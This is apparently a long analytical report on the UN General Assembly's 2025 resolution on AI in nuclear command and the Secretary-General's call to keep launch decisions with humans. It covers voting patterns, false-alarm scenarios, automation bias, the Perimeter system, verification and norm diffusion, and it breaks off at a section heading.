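| Plenary, whole text | 118 | 9 | 44 |

In committee, the paragraph on technical limits received 21 fewer votes in favour than the resolution as a whole. Eighteen fewer states took part in the vote on the paragraph, and only three more abstained. Many supporters seem to have skipped the separate votes, so the lower figure isn't strong evidence of disagreement about what AI can do.

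Nine states voted against the resolution in the plenary: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a UN press release. The opponents gained one vote after the committee stage. It seems to have been the Central African Republic's, since an incomplete list of the committee's opponents in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* has North Korea directly after Burundi. Mennesson and Harjani, writing in January 2026 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, add that China, India and Pakistan abstained. Six nuclear-armed states therefore voted against the resolution and three abstained.

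Unusually, Russia and North Korea voted with the United States against the resolution. Britain and France also voted no, but none of NATO's other 29 members did. Far more states opposed nuclear disarmament resolutions at the same session. Reaching Critical Will records 45 votes against the resolution supporting the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, and 39 against the annual text on speeding up disarmament commitments. Most of the governments that usually oppose such resolutions must have found the one on launch decisions more acceptable.

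The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against both resolutions. At least four of the nine states that voted against the nuclear resolution did not vote against the broader one, and far more states abstained on the nuclear resolution.

### Why did states with similar promises vote no or abstain?

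On 31 October, after the committee had voted, France delivered a joint explanation on behalf of the United States, Britain and itself. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) opens by affirming a shared goal of a world without nuclear weapons and the central role of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to RSIS, the three states objected that the AI resolution lacked balance because it did not reflect the benefits that AI could bring to nuclear command systems.

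The complaint is accurate as a description. The only opportunities the preamble mentions are using AI to verify disarmament and to make it more transparent. It does not mention earlier warning of an attack or more reliable communications, the benefits a nuclear-armed state would care about.

This objection still does not explain a vote against the resolution very well. Australia, a US ally, made much the same criticism but voted in favour. Its delegate wanted the text to say more about the opportunities of AI, but thought it sent an important signal about human control and welcomed its support for nuclear-armed states' existing commitments. China, whose reasoning was also similar according to RSIS, abstained. Since states with similar objections voted for, voted against and abstained, other considerations must have mattered too.

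One reason is probably the breadth of the text. A government may be sure that its leader will make the launch decision and still not want the Assembly to demand oversight of its sensors, communications and planning software. This applies particularly to China, whose 2024 pledge covered only the decision, and less to the three Western governments, whose formula already included "informing and executing".

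The request to publish policies and doctrines is another sensitive point. On 30 October, while explaining its vote on a different draft, China told the committee that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and depend on each country's circumstances. It objected to turning transparency measures into uniform standards. Mexico and its partners had written "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security" into paragraph 2 of the AI draft, but those words apply only to informing other forums, not to publishing. China may have abstained partly because of the request to publish, although its remarks that day did not concern the AI draft.

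Russia gave the fullest account of its opposition. Its delegate said it would be counterproductive to discuss AI in nuclear forces separately from strategic stability, the broader question of whether rivals have an incentive to strike first or build up their arsenals. He wanted states with nuclear weapons to lead any discussion. He also called the initiative premature, because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, and any commitment could be interpreted in different ways. He urged other delegations to vote against it as well.

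Russia's point about missing definitions has some merit. Paragraph 1 requires "control and oversight" without saying how much of either, and RSIS lists the meaning of both terms among the open questions. But paragraph 3 calls for states to work out common understandings, which might produce those definitions.

Russia's preferred forum was also not in use. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were holding no active discussions on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice. The Future of Life Institute had reported in early 2025 that a dialogue held since 2009 among experts and young scholars from the five nuclear-weapon States did not cover AI and nuclear weapons. Waiting for the nuclear powers to discuss the subject first would have meant an indefinite delay.

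According to RSIS, Pakistan complained that the resolution was too narrow because AI creates nuclear risks beyond command systems. For example, an AI system that helped an enemy find hidden missiles could make a weaker nuclear power feel less secure even if people still made every launch decision. RSIS reports that Pakistan also argued that the sponsors had overlooked differences in how states manage command systems and disclose information about them. India also explained its abstention, but Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation of vote on this draft from Israel or North Korea.

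RSIS offers a more general reason for the nuclear-weapon States' opposition. It argues that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about proper conduct, which these governments wanted to prevent. This fits the American record. In May 2024 the United States invited China and Russia to declare publicly that people would make nuclear decisions, but in 2025 it voted against a resolution urging nuclear-weapon States to make that declaration. It evidently still accepted the principle, which it restated five months after the vote, but was apparently unwilling to let the Assembly set the terms.

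The Trump administration's views on AI regulation may have added to this reluctance. Its delegation warned that the broader military AI resolution risked leading towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, but that warning was not about resolution 80/23. Britain and France also voted against it, so the American vote can't be attributed to Trump's policies alone.

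### Whom the resolution cites

In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the China–US statement of 16 November 2024 and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It also notes the policy of France and the United Kingdom to maintain human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. This wording matches the August 2022 paper. The United States had signed the same commitment, but the sponsors did not list it with the other two, perhaps because they thought mentioning the country once was enough.

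By quoting these promises, the sponsors made it harder for the four governments to object to the principle, but three of them voted against the text and China abstained.

The Assembly does not cite Guterres's call, the *New Agenda for Peace*, the Pact for the Future or the Seoul blueprint, although the blueprint was the most widely endorsed text on the subject at the time. The only other documents it cites are resolution 79/239, on military AI, and a paragraph on preventing nuclear war from the 1978 special session on disarmament. When Mexico's delegate introduced the draft, he credited the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mainly developing countries) and individual states with raising the concern, but did not mention the Secretary-General.

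The Assembly limits its demands to the period "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and some versions of the call, including Guterres's in June 2024, have a similar qualification. The phrase was already standard in disarmament texts, including drafts of the Pact, so the similarity is not evidence that Mexico took it from him.

### From the Review Conference to the end of 2026

At the NPT Review Conference of April and May 2026, the five nuclear-weapon States had a chance to turn their separate statements into a shared one. Guterres repeated his call at the opening. The United States and Russia restated their positions in national reports, and France recalled the August 2022 commitment in its report. But the conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row.

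Kimball blames the five for weakening the draft before it failed by removing passages that would have committed them to begin negotiations on disarmament, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft kept only a call for "constructive dialogue" based on mutual respect. Kimball leads a group that campaigns for disarmament, so the five would no doubt describe the bargaining differently. He does not mention any passage on AI in the draft.

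The US delegation claimed to have proposed multilateral talks on "transparency, risk reduction, and nuclear testing". AI in nuclear command could fit under risk reduction, but Kimball thought the offer was too vague to lead to action. Kimball also saw disagreement among the five over whether and how to reduce nuclear risks.

In June, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such meeting under UN auspices. The UN's disarmament office organised it under resolution 80/58, which called for an informal exchange on the risks and opportunities of military AI. Such exchanges do not produce commitments, and Kimball called the results inconclusive. He wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear command to a standing group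 of government experts. He based this idea on paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. They could use it to build on what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, but it is not yet clear whether it covers nuclear decisions. A general dialogue on AI could easily leave them out, and the 2024 statement does not oblige either government to raise them.

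The Assembly's own follow-up depended on the agenda item from paragraph 4, which lets states submit another resolution but doesn't require them to. RSIS had described the resolution as establishing a platform for continuing dialogue, a generous description given that its main sponsor had promised it created no new process.

The First Committee discussed nuclear weapons again in October 2026, and India made its statement there on human decisions on 19 October. Later that month the committee adopted Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. The text refers to the Review Conference's failure to reach consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). A successor to resolution 80/23 would probably have come to a vote around the same time, but in early December there was no known record of one.

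## What would the call forbid if states followed it?

Read literally, the call forbids only letting a machine decide, in place of a person, to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state is known to want this, so following the call would change little today. AI could still detect an attack, describe it to the leader, suggest a response and deliver the order.

The comparison below uses the June 2024 version of the call, that any decision to use nuclear weapons must be "made by humans, not machines or algorithms", because it is the most exact. The version in the United Nations press record of September 2025, "must rest with humans — not machines", gives the same results. Other formulas go further than the call. The Biden–Xi formula is "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The France–UK formula, which the United States also signed in 2022, extends human control and involvement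 to all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. Resolution 80/23 demands human "control and oversight" of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

| Arrangement | The call | Biden–Xi formula | France–UK formula | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI merges sensor data into a warning | Allows | Allows | Allows, if people control and take part in the critical steps | Allows, under human control and oversight |
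| AI ranks response options for a leader | Allows, if the leader can reject them all | Allows, on the same condition | Allows, if people control and take part in the critical steps | Allows, under human control and oversight |
| AI transmits or carries out an order a human has given | Allows | Allows | Forbids full automation of the critical steps | Allows, under human control and oversight |
| A system launches by itself when leaders are cut off | Forbids, unless an order given in advance counts as the decision | Forbids, with the same doubt | Forbids | Forbids |

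None of the four texts bans AI from nuclear command. The UN General Assembly lists systems "that integrate artificial intelligence technology" among those that people must control, so it accepts that such systems will exist. Only the Secretary-General's December 2024 remark that states must avoid integrating AI with nuclear weapons "at all costs" could rule out the first three arrangements.

### AI before and after the decision

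Some automation in early warning is decades old. Cold War systems followed rules that people had written, and passed information to officers who judged whether an attack was under way (Saltini 2025, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*). Newer models learn patterns from data, and could vet possible missile launches before anyone informs the leadership, spot launch preparations in satellite images, or help tell one kind of attack from another. But people can't easily trace how such a model reached its output, and Saltini found that making a model easier to interpret reduced its performance. An armed force that chose the best-performing detector might therefore get the one whose alarms are hardest for officers to check.

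The call doesn't cover this arrangement, because sorting signals is not deciding whether to launch. The France–UK formula does cover it, because a warning informs that decision. How much the formula would forbid depends on what "critical" means, and Su and colleagues find that governments have not fully specified which actions they mean. If only the final assessment is critical, software could do all the sorting before it. If classifying each signal is critical too, people would have to check so many signals that the software would save them little time. Each government can choose its own reading, so the formula might forbid little more than the call does. The resolution has a similar weakness, because it doesn't define "control" or "oversight".

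Using software to rank options brings it closer to making the choice. Kimball describes leaders with little time receiving a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. If the software ranked a limited strike first and left out the option of waiting, the President would still make the decision, which would satisfy the call, but he would be choosing from the options the software had listed. Kimball would forbid this use of software. He wants states to keep AI-assisted software out of target selection, both in war plans and during a nuclear conflict.

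Once a person has decided to launch, software that picks a working radio link and delivers the order unchanged raises no problem under the call. Software that has to make choices while carrying out the order is harder to judge. If a President ordered a strike on ten missile silos and the system found two of them empty, it might assign those warheads to other targets. The machine would then have chosen where some of the weapons landed, even though the President made the decision to use them. The France–UK formula covers this case because it includes "executing". The formula would also be hard to reconcile with replacing the launch crews, which the call allows.

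People usually imagine the fourth arrangement when they hear the call. *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, an article by the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), refers to the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a supercomputer seizes nuclear command. A real system would more probably act on instructions from its own government.

### A false alarm, minute by minute

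Every formula allows the first two arrangements as long as people take part. Their participation may give little protection, for example in a false alarm.

Suppose an American satellite picks up sunlight reflected from clouds, and the software merging its data with other sources misclassifies the signal as several missiles rising from Russia. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, so everyone involved believes warheads will land at about minute 30.

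Radars would not detect intercontinental missiles until about minute ten. Until then, a blank radar screen is consistent with both a real attack and a false alarm, so the officers have only the satellites and the software to go by. They report high confidence. The President joins the call, and the commander of the nuclear forces briefs him on options that software has ranked. Some analysts estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to decide. If he gave the order at minute nine, land-based missiles, which cannot be recalled, could leave their silos by about minute eleven, just when the radars should start to show that nothing is coming.

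People acted at every stage. Officers assessed the warning, a commander gave advice, the President chose to launch, and crews turned their keys. The launch would comply with the call and with the Biden–Xi formula, even though the only evidence of an attack came from a machine. The government could plausibly claim that it also complied with the other two texts.

The President could wait for the radars, which would probably expose the error. But AI could weaken the American safeguard of checking infrared data against radar. If the same program classified both signals, a flaw in it could make both appear to confirm an attack. An attack from a submarine near the coast would also leave less time to wait.

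Even with a highly accurate warning system, the President would need to know how likely an attack was to judge how far to trust an alarm. An imaginary system might detect 99 of every 100 real attacks and give a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day were one in 100,000, a million days would bring about ten attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. In a crisis so severe that the daily chance of attack was one in 100, about 99 of every 100 alarms from the same system would be real.

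The chance that the alarm is real therefore depends largely on how likely an attack was beforehand, which the sensors cannot measure. Somebody has to judge the other side's intentions, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he dismissed the Soviet system's report of an American attack. A human decision adds protection only if the person has the time and independent information to make that judgement.

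In their 2022 paper, France, Britain and the United States separately committed themselves to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", according to Su, Chernavskikh and Wan. This passage doesn't mention AI, and the General Assembly did not quote it in resolution 80/23. In the false alarm described above, this commitment would help more than the promise of human control, if a government could keep it while missiles appeared to be on the way.

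Some leaders would have far less time than an American President. During the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The attack was real but conventional, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. But no leader can deliberate in 45 seconds, and Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI to speed up its response.

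The time available for a launch decision also depends on policy. A government that plans to launch before enemy warheads land has to decide while they are in flight, but one that is confident its forces would survive can wait. Su and colleagues find that states with such launch-on-warning postures seem to be holding to them more firmly. They have not found AI directly associated with these postures so far, and suggest that governments could start by recognising the risk of combining the two. Kimball goes further, arguing that nuclear-armed states should move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A state could comply fully with the Secretary-General's call without taking either step.

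### Why an officer might believe the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the importance of the task justifies. In nuclear warning, it could lead people to miss an attack because the system gave no alert, or to start a war by acting on a false alert.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest that one reason people defer too readily to a model is that its recommendations can appear more objective than a colleague's. Experience can make this worse. Research by Lyell and Coiera, cited in a recent study of American cadets, found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers could therefore be least prepared to doubt a warning system that had worked perfectly for twenty years.

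That study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested whether future officers are especially prone to the bias. Its survey experiment took place in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory international relations course, 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, drawn from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults.

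Each participant tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers could therefore measure both undue trust in the algorithm and algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

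The result suggests that military education and familiarity with AI may help the officers who assess warnings, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. Taking part was voluntary, and a typical cadet finished in twelve minutes, at no risk to anyone. A target identification exercise also differs greatly from ten minutes in which a nuclear attack seems to be under way. The call puts a political leader in charge, and that leader may never have had a cadet's training.

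Distrust of machines can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. The crew's decision would also have satisfied the call, which requires a human to decide but cannot ensure that the decision is a good one.

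It is also difficult to say at what point people who rely on AI lose control, because AI is entering early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance at the same time, as Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, pointed out. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) quotes his warning that the margin for human judgement "is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain".

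### Perimeter and orders given in advance

The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, in case an attack killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. Perimeter raises the hardest question about the call's wording, which is whether a leader can make the decision in advance and leave a machine to carry it out.

Official confirmation of Perimeter is thin. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty. Most of what outsiders know about how it worked comes from former Soviet officers and designers, on whose accounts the journalist David Hoffman drew in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009). On those accounts it worked in stages:

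1. The leadership switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether its links to the military command still worked.
3. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to a small crew in a protected bunker.
4. The crew could then fire command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces as they flew.

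According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and decided against it. The popular belief that the system could start a nuclear war with no human involved remains a rumour. There is no public evidence that Russia has since removed the crew or added modern AI.

Perimeter, with a crew in the bunker, probably satisfies the call, because Guterres asked for humans to decide and did not specify which humans. Britain's 2022 pledge is stricter because it promises "human political control", and duty officers are not political leaders. The resolution is harder to apply. The General Assembly wants states to affirm that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The crew would make the decision, but an automated check would have initiated it by giving them the authority. Perimeter's original sensors were presumably not AI in the modern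 sense, so a government could argue that this part of the resolution did not apply to them.

People would disagree about whether the call forbids a version without a crew. Its defenders could argue that the leader made the decision when he switched the system on, and that the machine only carried out his order once his conditions were met. That argument fits the June 2024 wording badly, because an algorithm would have to establish before a launch that the conditions were met. When the leader approves the rule, he does not know whether he will be dead or merely out of contact, or whether the explosions will be real.

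Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, made a serious argument that the system reduced the risk of a hasty launch. He reasoned that leaders who knew retaliation was certain even after their deaths could wait to find out whether a warning was false. A rule against automatic retaliation would remove that reassurance and might push a nervous leader towards launching on warning. But the version of Perimeter with a crew offers much of the same benefit, so the argument supports delegating launch authority to people more than it supports full automation.

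Karakaev's later remarks suggest that Russia's commanders don't favour full automation either, at least for now. Su and colleagues quote a December 2024 interview in which he called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", because even the AI for routine tasks was not yet fully studied. He added that the weapons need "constant human attention".

### Is a rule on the final decision too narrow?

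The false alarm supports two views of the "human in the loop" principle. Kimball accepts the principle as necessary but calls it clearly insufficient. Experts cited by Su and colleagues go further, calling such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states add benchmarks and ways to enforce them.

Some dangers come from AI used outside nuclear command, as Pakistan objected in 2025. If AI could find a state's hidden missiles, its government might be tempted to strike before losing them. Su and colleagues also report that Ukraine used AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025 to damage Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. When a radar is damaged, officers have less information to check whether an alarm is real. In both cases humans could still make every nuclear decision, but the risk of a bad one would be higher.

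Critics have proposed several additions. Kimball wants "firebreaks", barriers that stop a chain of automated steps until a person approves the next one. For instance, warning software would remain physically disconnected from the systems that launch missiles. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan want states to work out how much human control they need, and to set red lines for which types of AI they may integrate into nuclear systems and how deeply.

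These proposals fill gaps in the call without conflicting with it. They weaken the case that the call is a sufficient safeguard, but Guterres did not claim it was. He usually made the call alongside demands for disarmament or other limits on military AI.

### Can anyone check?

Saltini objected in February 2025 that not all of the five nuclear-weapon States had declared that humans have the final say, and that even if they all did, there would be no simple way to verify it. Russia made its statement in 2026, but her objection about verification still stands.

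Arms control has traditionally relied on counting things that are hard to hide. Kimball proposes a freeze on missile launchers partly because each side could check it from a distance with its own intelligence. But a satellite photograph of a silo can't show whether a person or a program approves the launch. To check that, inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and what they learned could help an enemy disable those systems. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors left.

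Partial remedies exist. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, which draws on talks among experts from the five nuclear-weapon States between 2022 and 2024, suggests that each state regularly audit the AI in its own nuclear command and build in fail-safes. Resolution 80/23 asks states to report voluntarily on their measures. Su and colleagues suggest that states which already cooperate on nuclear matters develop common ways to assess AI risks. They compare this with past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. These measures could build confidence, but a rival would still have to take much of it on trust.

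The lack of verification matters less here than it would for a limit on warheads. A state might gain an advantage over its rivals by secretly keeping extra warheads, but secretly letting a computer launch its missiles would expose it to accidental war and take away its leader's most important power. Most governments therefore have their own reasons to comply. Suspicion is a greater danger than cheating, because a government that wrongly believed its rival had automated retaliation might automate its own forces, and a pledge that nobody can check would do little to reassure it.

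### Does human control make the weapons acceptable?

Another objection comes from governments without nuclear weapons. If states keep repeating that a human must decide, they may seem to agree that a human is entitled to decide. Su and colleagues report that the nuclear sentence was left out of the American declaration of 2023 because officials from such states questioned it. In closed meetings, these officials said that focusing on human control might inadvertently legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. Publicly, the United States said only that the subject needed "much more discussion".

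The critics have some grounds for concern. The three Western governments made their 2022 pledge in a paper, "Principles and responsible practices for nuclear weapon states", where it supports the idea that a state can possess nuclear weapons responsibly. All five nuclear-weapon States could adopt the same pledge without giving up any warheads.

Supporters can reply that Guterres sometimes limited the call to the period until nuclear weapons are eliminated, and that the General Assembly did so throughout resolution 80/23. The resolution also states that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. A rule about who decides on a launch does not have to imply that the launch would be lawful. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan cite the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross that it is "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in accordance with humanitarian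 law.

This reply is weaker for versions of the call that lack the word "until", because a nuclear-armed state could quote them without mentioning disarmament. But refusing any rule until the weapons are gone could leave the question of whether machines may make launch decisions unsettled for decades.

### What rivals can accept

The best argument for the narrow wording is that rival states have accepted something very close to it. Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons two months after China declined to sign the broader Seoul text. Saltini finds that the five nuclear-weapon States seem to agree implicitly that people must ultimately make such decisions, and that Russian experts share this view.

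Wider rules lead to disputes about degrees of human control. In talks on autonomous weapons, according to Su and colleagues, Russia has called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement", while the United States prefers to speak of human judgement rather than control. A rule on the final decision avoids much of this, because whether a person made that decision is a yes-or-no question. The answer can still be disputed, as with Perimeter, but such cases are rare.

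It is fair to object that governments accept the rule because they give up nothing by doing so, but that could change. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind may push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces, and shorter warning times would add to the pressure. A government that had publicly promised to keep the decision with people would have to break its word to automate the launch decision itself, and it is easier to obtain that promise before anyone has a reason to refuse it.

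India abstained on resolution 80/23, which covers the whole command system, but in October 2026 it endorsed the principle that humans should decide, News India Times reported. It might well have voted for a narrower resolution containing only that principle, although such a resolution would have done nothing to prevent a launch on a false alarm.

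## How much influence does a Secretary-General have on nuclear-armed states?

There is little evidence that Guterres changed how any nuclear-armed state commands its weapons, or that any of them promised human control because he asked. The United States, Britain and France had committed to human control a year before he first called for it. He may have had more effect on governments without nuclear weapons, by keeping the subject in public view.

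### How a standard spreads among states

In political science, a norm is a shared standard of proper conduct, and a norm entrepreneur is a person or body that tries to persuade states to accept a new one. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the best-known account of this process, divides the life of a successful norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation.

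While a norm is emerging, the people promoting it, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross, which then promoted the first Geneva Convention. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and the UN is one. But Finnemore and Sikkink point out that international bodies can rarely coerce powerful states into accepting a norm, so these bodies have to rely on persuasion.

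In a cascade, states adopt the norm quickly, even where nobody at home is demanding it. After the first American women's rights convention in 1848, it took more than eighty years for twenty countries to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Governments join at this stage to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and be well thought of. Many norms never reach the last stage, internalisation, when people take the norm for granted and no longer debate it.

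Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that a cascade rarely starts before a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that some states matter more than others. "Critical" states include those without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. In the campaign against landmines, France and Britain were critical because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not.

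Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold for a norm cascade is a third of states, or 65 of the UN's 193 members. The Seoul blueprint on military AI fell just short of that, with about 60 signatories, and resolution 80/23 was well above it, with 118 votes in favour. But only the nine nuclear-armed states could hand a launch decision to a machine, so they are the critical states here. Three of them had promised human control by August 2022, and four more followed between 2024 and 2026. This looks like a small cascade that began before Guterres said anything. However, Finnemore and Sikkink based their threshold on campaigns that involved dozens of states, so it probably means little in a group of nine.

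Like many international norms, the rule also began inside one country, as Finnemore and Sikkink's account would lead one to expect. An American advisory commission proposed it in 2021, the US government adopted it, and American diplomats then tried to get others to accept it. Finnemore and Sikkink say that a norm usually has to enter specific international rules or organisations before it can cascade, partly because this settles what counts as a violation. That has hardly happened here, since the General Assembly's resolution doesn't define "control".

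### What the office adds

Kofi Annan, Secretary-General from 1997 to 2006, distinguished three political roles in the job in his *Foreword* to a book about the office (Annan, 2006): the discreet mediator, the public spokesman for universal values, and the norm entrepreneur, who makes proposals to states. The mediator needs good relations with every government, which often means avoiding public comment, while the spokesman has to condemn some of them. As a norm entrepreneur, the Secretary-General needs a sense of "what the traffic will bear", which he gets largely from private conversations. Annan warned that states almost never accept such proposals unchanged.

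The Secretary-General also needs the governments he is trying to persuade. In his *Introduction* to the same book, Chesterman notes that the Secretary-General depends on states for both legitimacy and resources. In October 2026, when the UN was badly short of money, Guterres said he had "no power" against rivalry between the great powers, according to *Cine îi ia locul lui Guterres la ONU?*, a Romanian news report by DCNews.

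Secretaries-General have still shaped international rules. Johnstone (2007), in *The secretary-general as norm entrepreneur*, gives these examples:

- Dag Hammarskjöld helped invent armed peacekeeping in 1956 and set out principles that still guide it.
- U Thant sent observers to Yemen in 1963, which implied that its civil war was not a purely internal matter.
- Javier Pérez de Cuéllar stated in 1991 that a Security Council resolution on Iraq did not allow the UN to deploy troops or police there without the government's consent.
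- Boutros Boutros-Ghali argued in 1996 that the UN's promotion of democracy was consistent with the Charter.

In each example, the Secretary-General was either running an operation or interpreting a text that states had already accepted. He could set a precedent by acting, and governments that disagreed had to object afterwards. If that pattern holds, he should have little influence on nuclear command, where the UN runs no operations and no treaty specifies who makes the launch decision. Guterres came closest to the pattern in April 2026, when he linked his call to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but he was asking the parties to add to the treaty's meaning.

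### Four kinds of influence

A Secretary-General can influence a rule in several ways, and different evidence would show each of them.

| Kind of influence | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Originating a rule | He stated it before any government did, and the first governments to adopt it credited him |
| Spreading it | Governments adopted it after he asked, borrowed his wording or cited him, or officials testified that he persuaded them |
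| Placing it on an agenda | An international body took up the subject because he asked |
| Changing conduct | A government changed its doctrine, procedures or equipment and gave the rule as a reason |

The dates show that the Secretary-General did not originate the commitment to keep nuclear launch decisions with humans. He may have helped spread it, since China, Russia, India and Pakistan all made their known statements after July 2023. But Washington was also asking China and Russia for the same declaration, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed human control at a bilateral meeting six months later.

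Borrowed wording would help to separate these two influences. None of Guterres's distinctive phrases, such as "human agency", "machines or algorithms" and "humanity never cedes control", appears in the known statements by nuclear-armed states. Those governments do use the words "human control", as he does, but campaigners against autonomous weapons had made that phrase common about ten years earlier. The Seoul blueprint, by contrast, closely follows the Western formula.

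Resolution 80/23 and Pakistan's comment on military AI also cite governments, not Guterres. These clues are limited because a government can adopt an idea without copying or crediting anyone. Testimony from the officials who negotiated the November 2024 statement would be better evidence than wording or dates.

Guterres's influence on the agenda was informal. He made the call in speeches at Security Council debates on AI that Britain and South Korea had convened. Mexico led the effort that put AI in nuclear command on the General Assembly's agenda, and it did not mention him. Guterres could have brought the subject to the Council himself under Article 99 of the Charter, but there is no sign that he tried. Annan wrote that he had never needed to invoke that article formally. Guterres invoked it in December 2023 over the war in Gaza, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution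 demanding a ceasefire.

Changed conduct is the hardest kind of influence to observe, because governments keep their command systems secret. The three Western governments and Russia all described human control as their existing practice, which suggests that their conduct did not change.

The Secretary-General's broadest demand is that states avoid integrating AI with nuclear weapons, but the US nuclear command is using more AI.

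### Ban Ki-moon's five points

Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, also tried to influence the nuclear-armed states. On 24 October 2008, in a speech at UN headquarters, he made a five-point proposal:

1. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, especially the nuclear-weapon States, should negotiate on disarmament. They could aim for a convention banning nuclear weapons or for a framework of separate agreements that reinforce each other.
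2. The Security Council's permanent members should start talks on security during disarmament, and could assure states without nuclear weapons that they would not use or threaten to use such weapons against them.
3. States should strengthen the law, for example by bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force and negotiating a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons.
4. The nuclear-weapon States should send the UN their accounts of what they are doing to disarm, so that the public can read them.
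5. States should take further measures, including the elimination of other weapons of mass destruction and limits on missiles and space weapons.

In May 2010 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including all five nuclear-weapon States, gave Ban something Guterres did not get: they agreed on a final document that mentions his proposal by name and summarises its first point. But they wrote only that the conference "notes" the proposal, a verb that commits nobody to anything in UN drafting.

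Ban also seems to have had some effect on reporting. The same document encouraged the five to agree on a standard form for reports and invited the Secretary-General to set up a public collection of them. All five submitted reports in 2014. The treaty's parties had already asked for regular reports in 2000, so Ban did not invent the practice. It later proved useful on human control, since the United States and Russia made their 2026 statements in such national reports.

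Other developments are harder to credit to Ban. He had suggested that the Security Council hold a summit on nuclear disarmament, and Barack Obama chaired one in September 2009. But Obama had already committed himself to a world without nuclear weapons in a speech in Prague that April, and four retired American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had made the goal respectable in Washington in 2007. The five nuclear-weapon States began regular talks in London in 2009, but a British minister had proposed a meeting of their experts eight months before Ban's speech. Ban was also lucky that a sympathetic American president took office soon after he made his proposal, an advantage Guterres did not have with the Trump administration.

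The five nuclear-weapon States took up the request from Ban that required the least of them, but they never began negotiating the convention he wanted. In July 2017, six months after he left office, 122 other states adopted the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, so his largest request appealed mainly to governments that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

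### The autonomous weapons treaty that Guterres wanted by 2026

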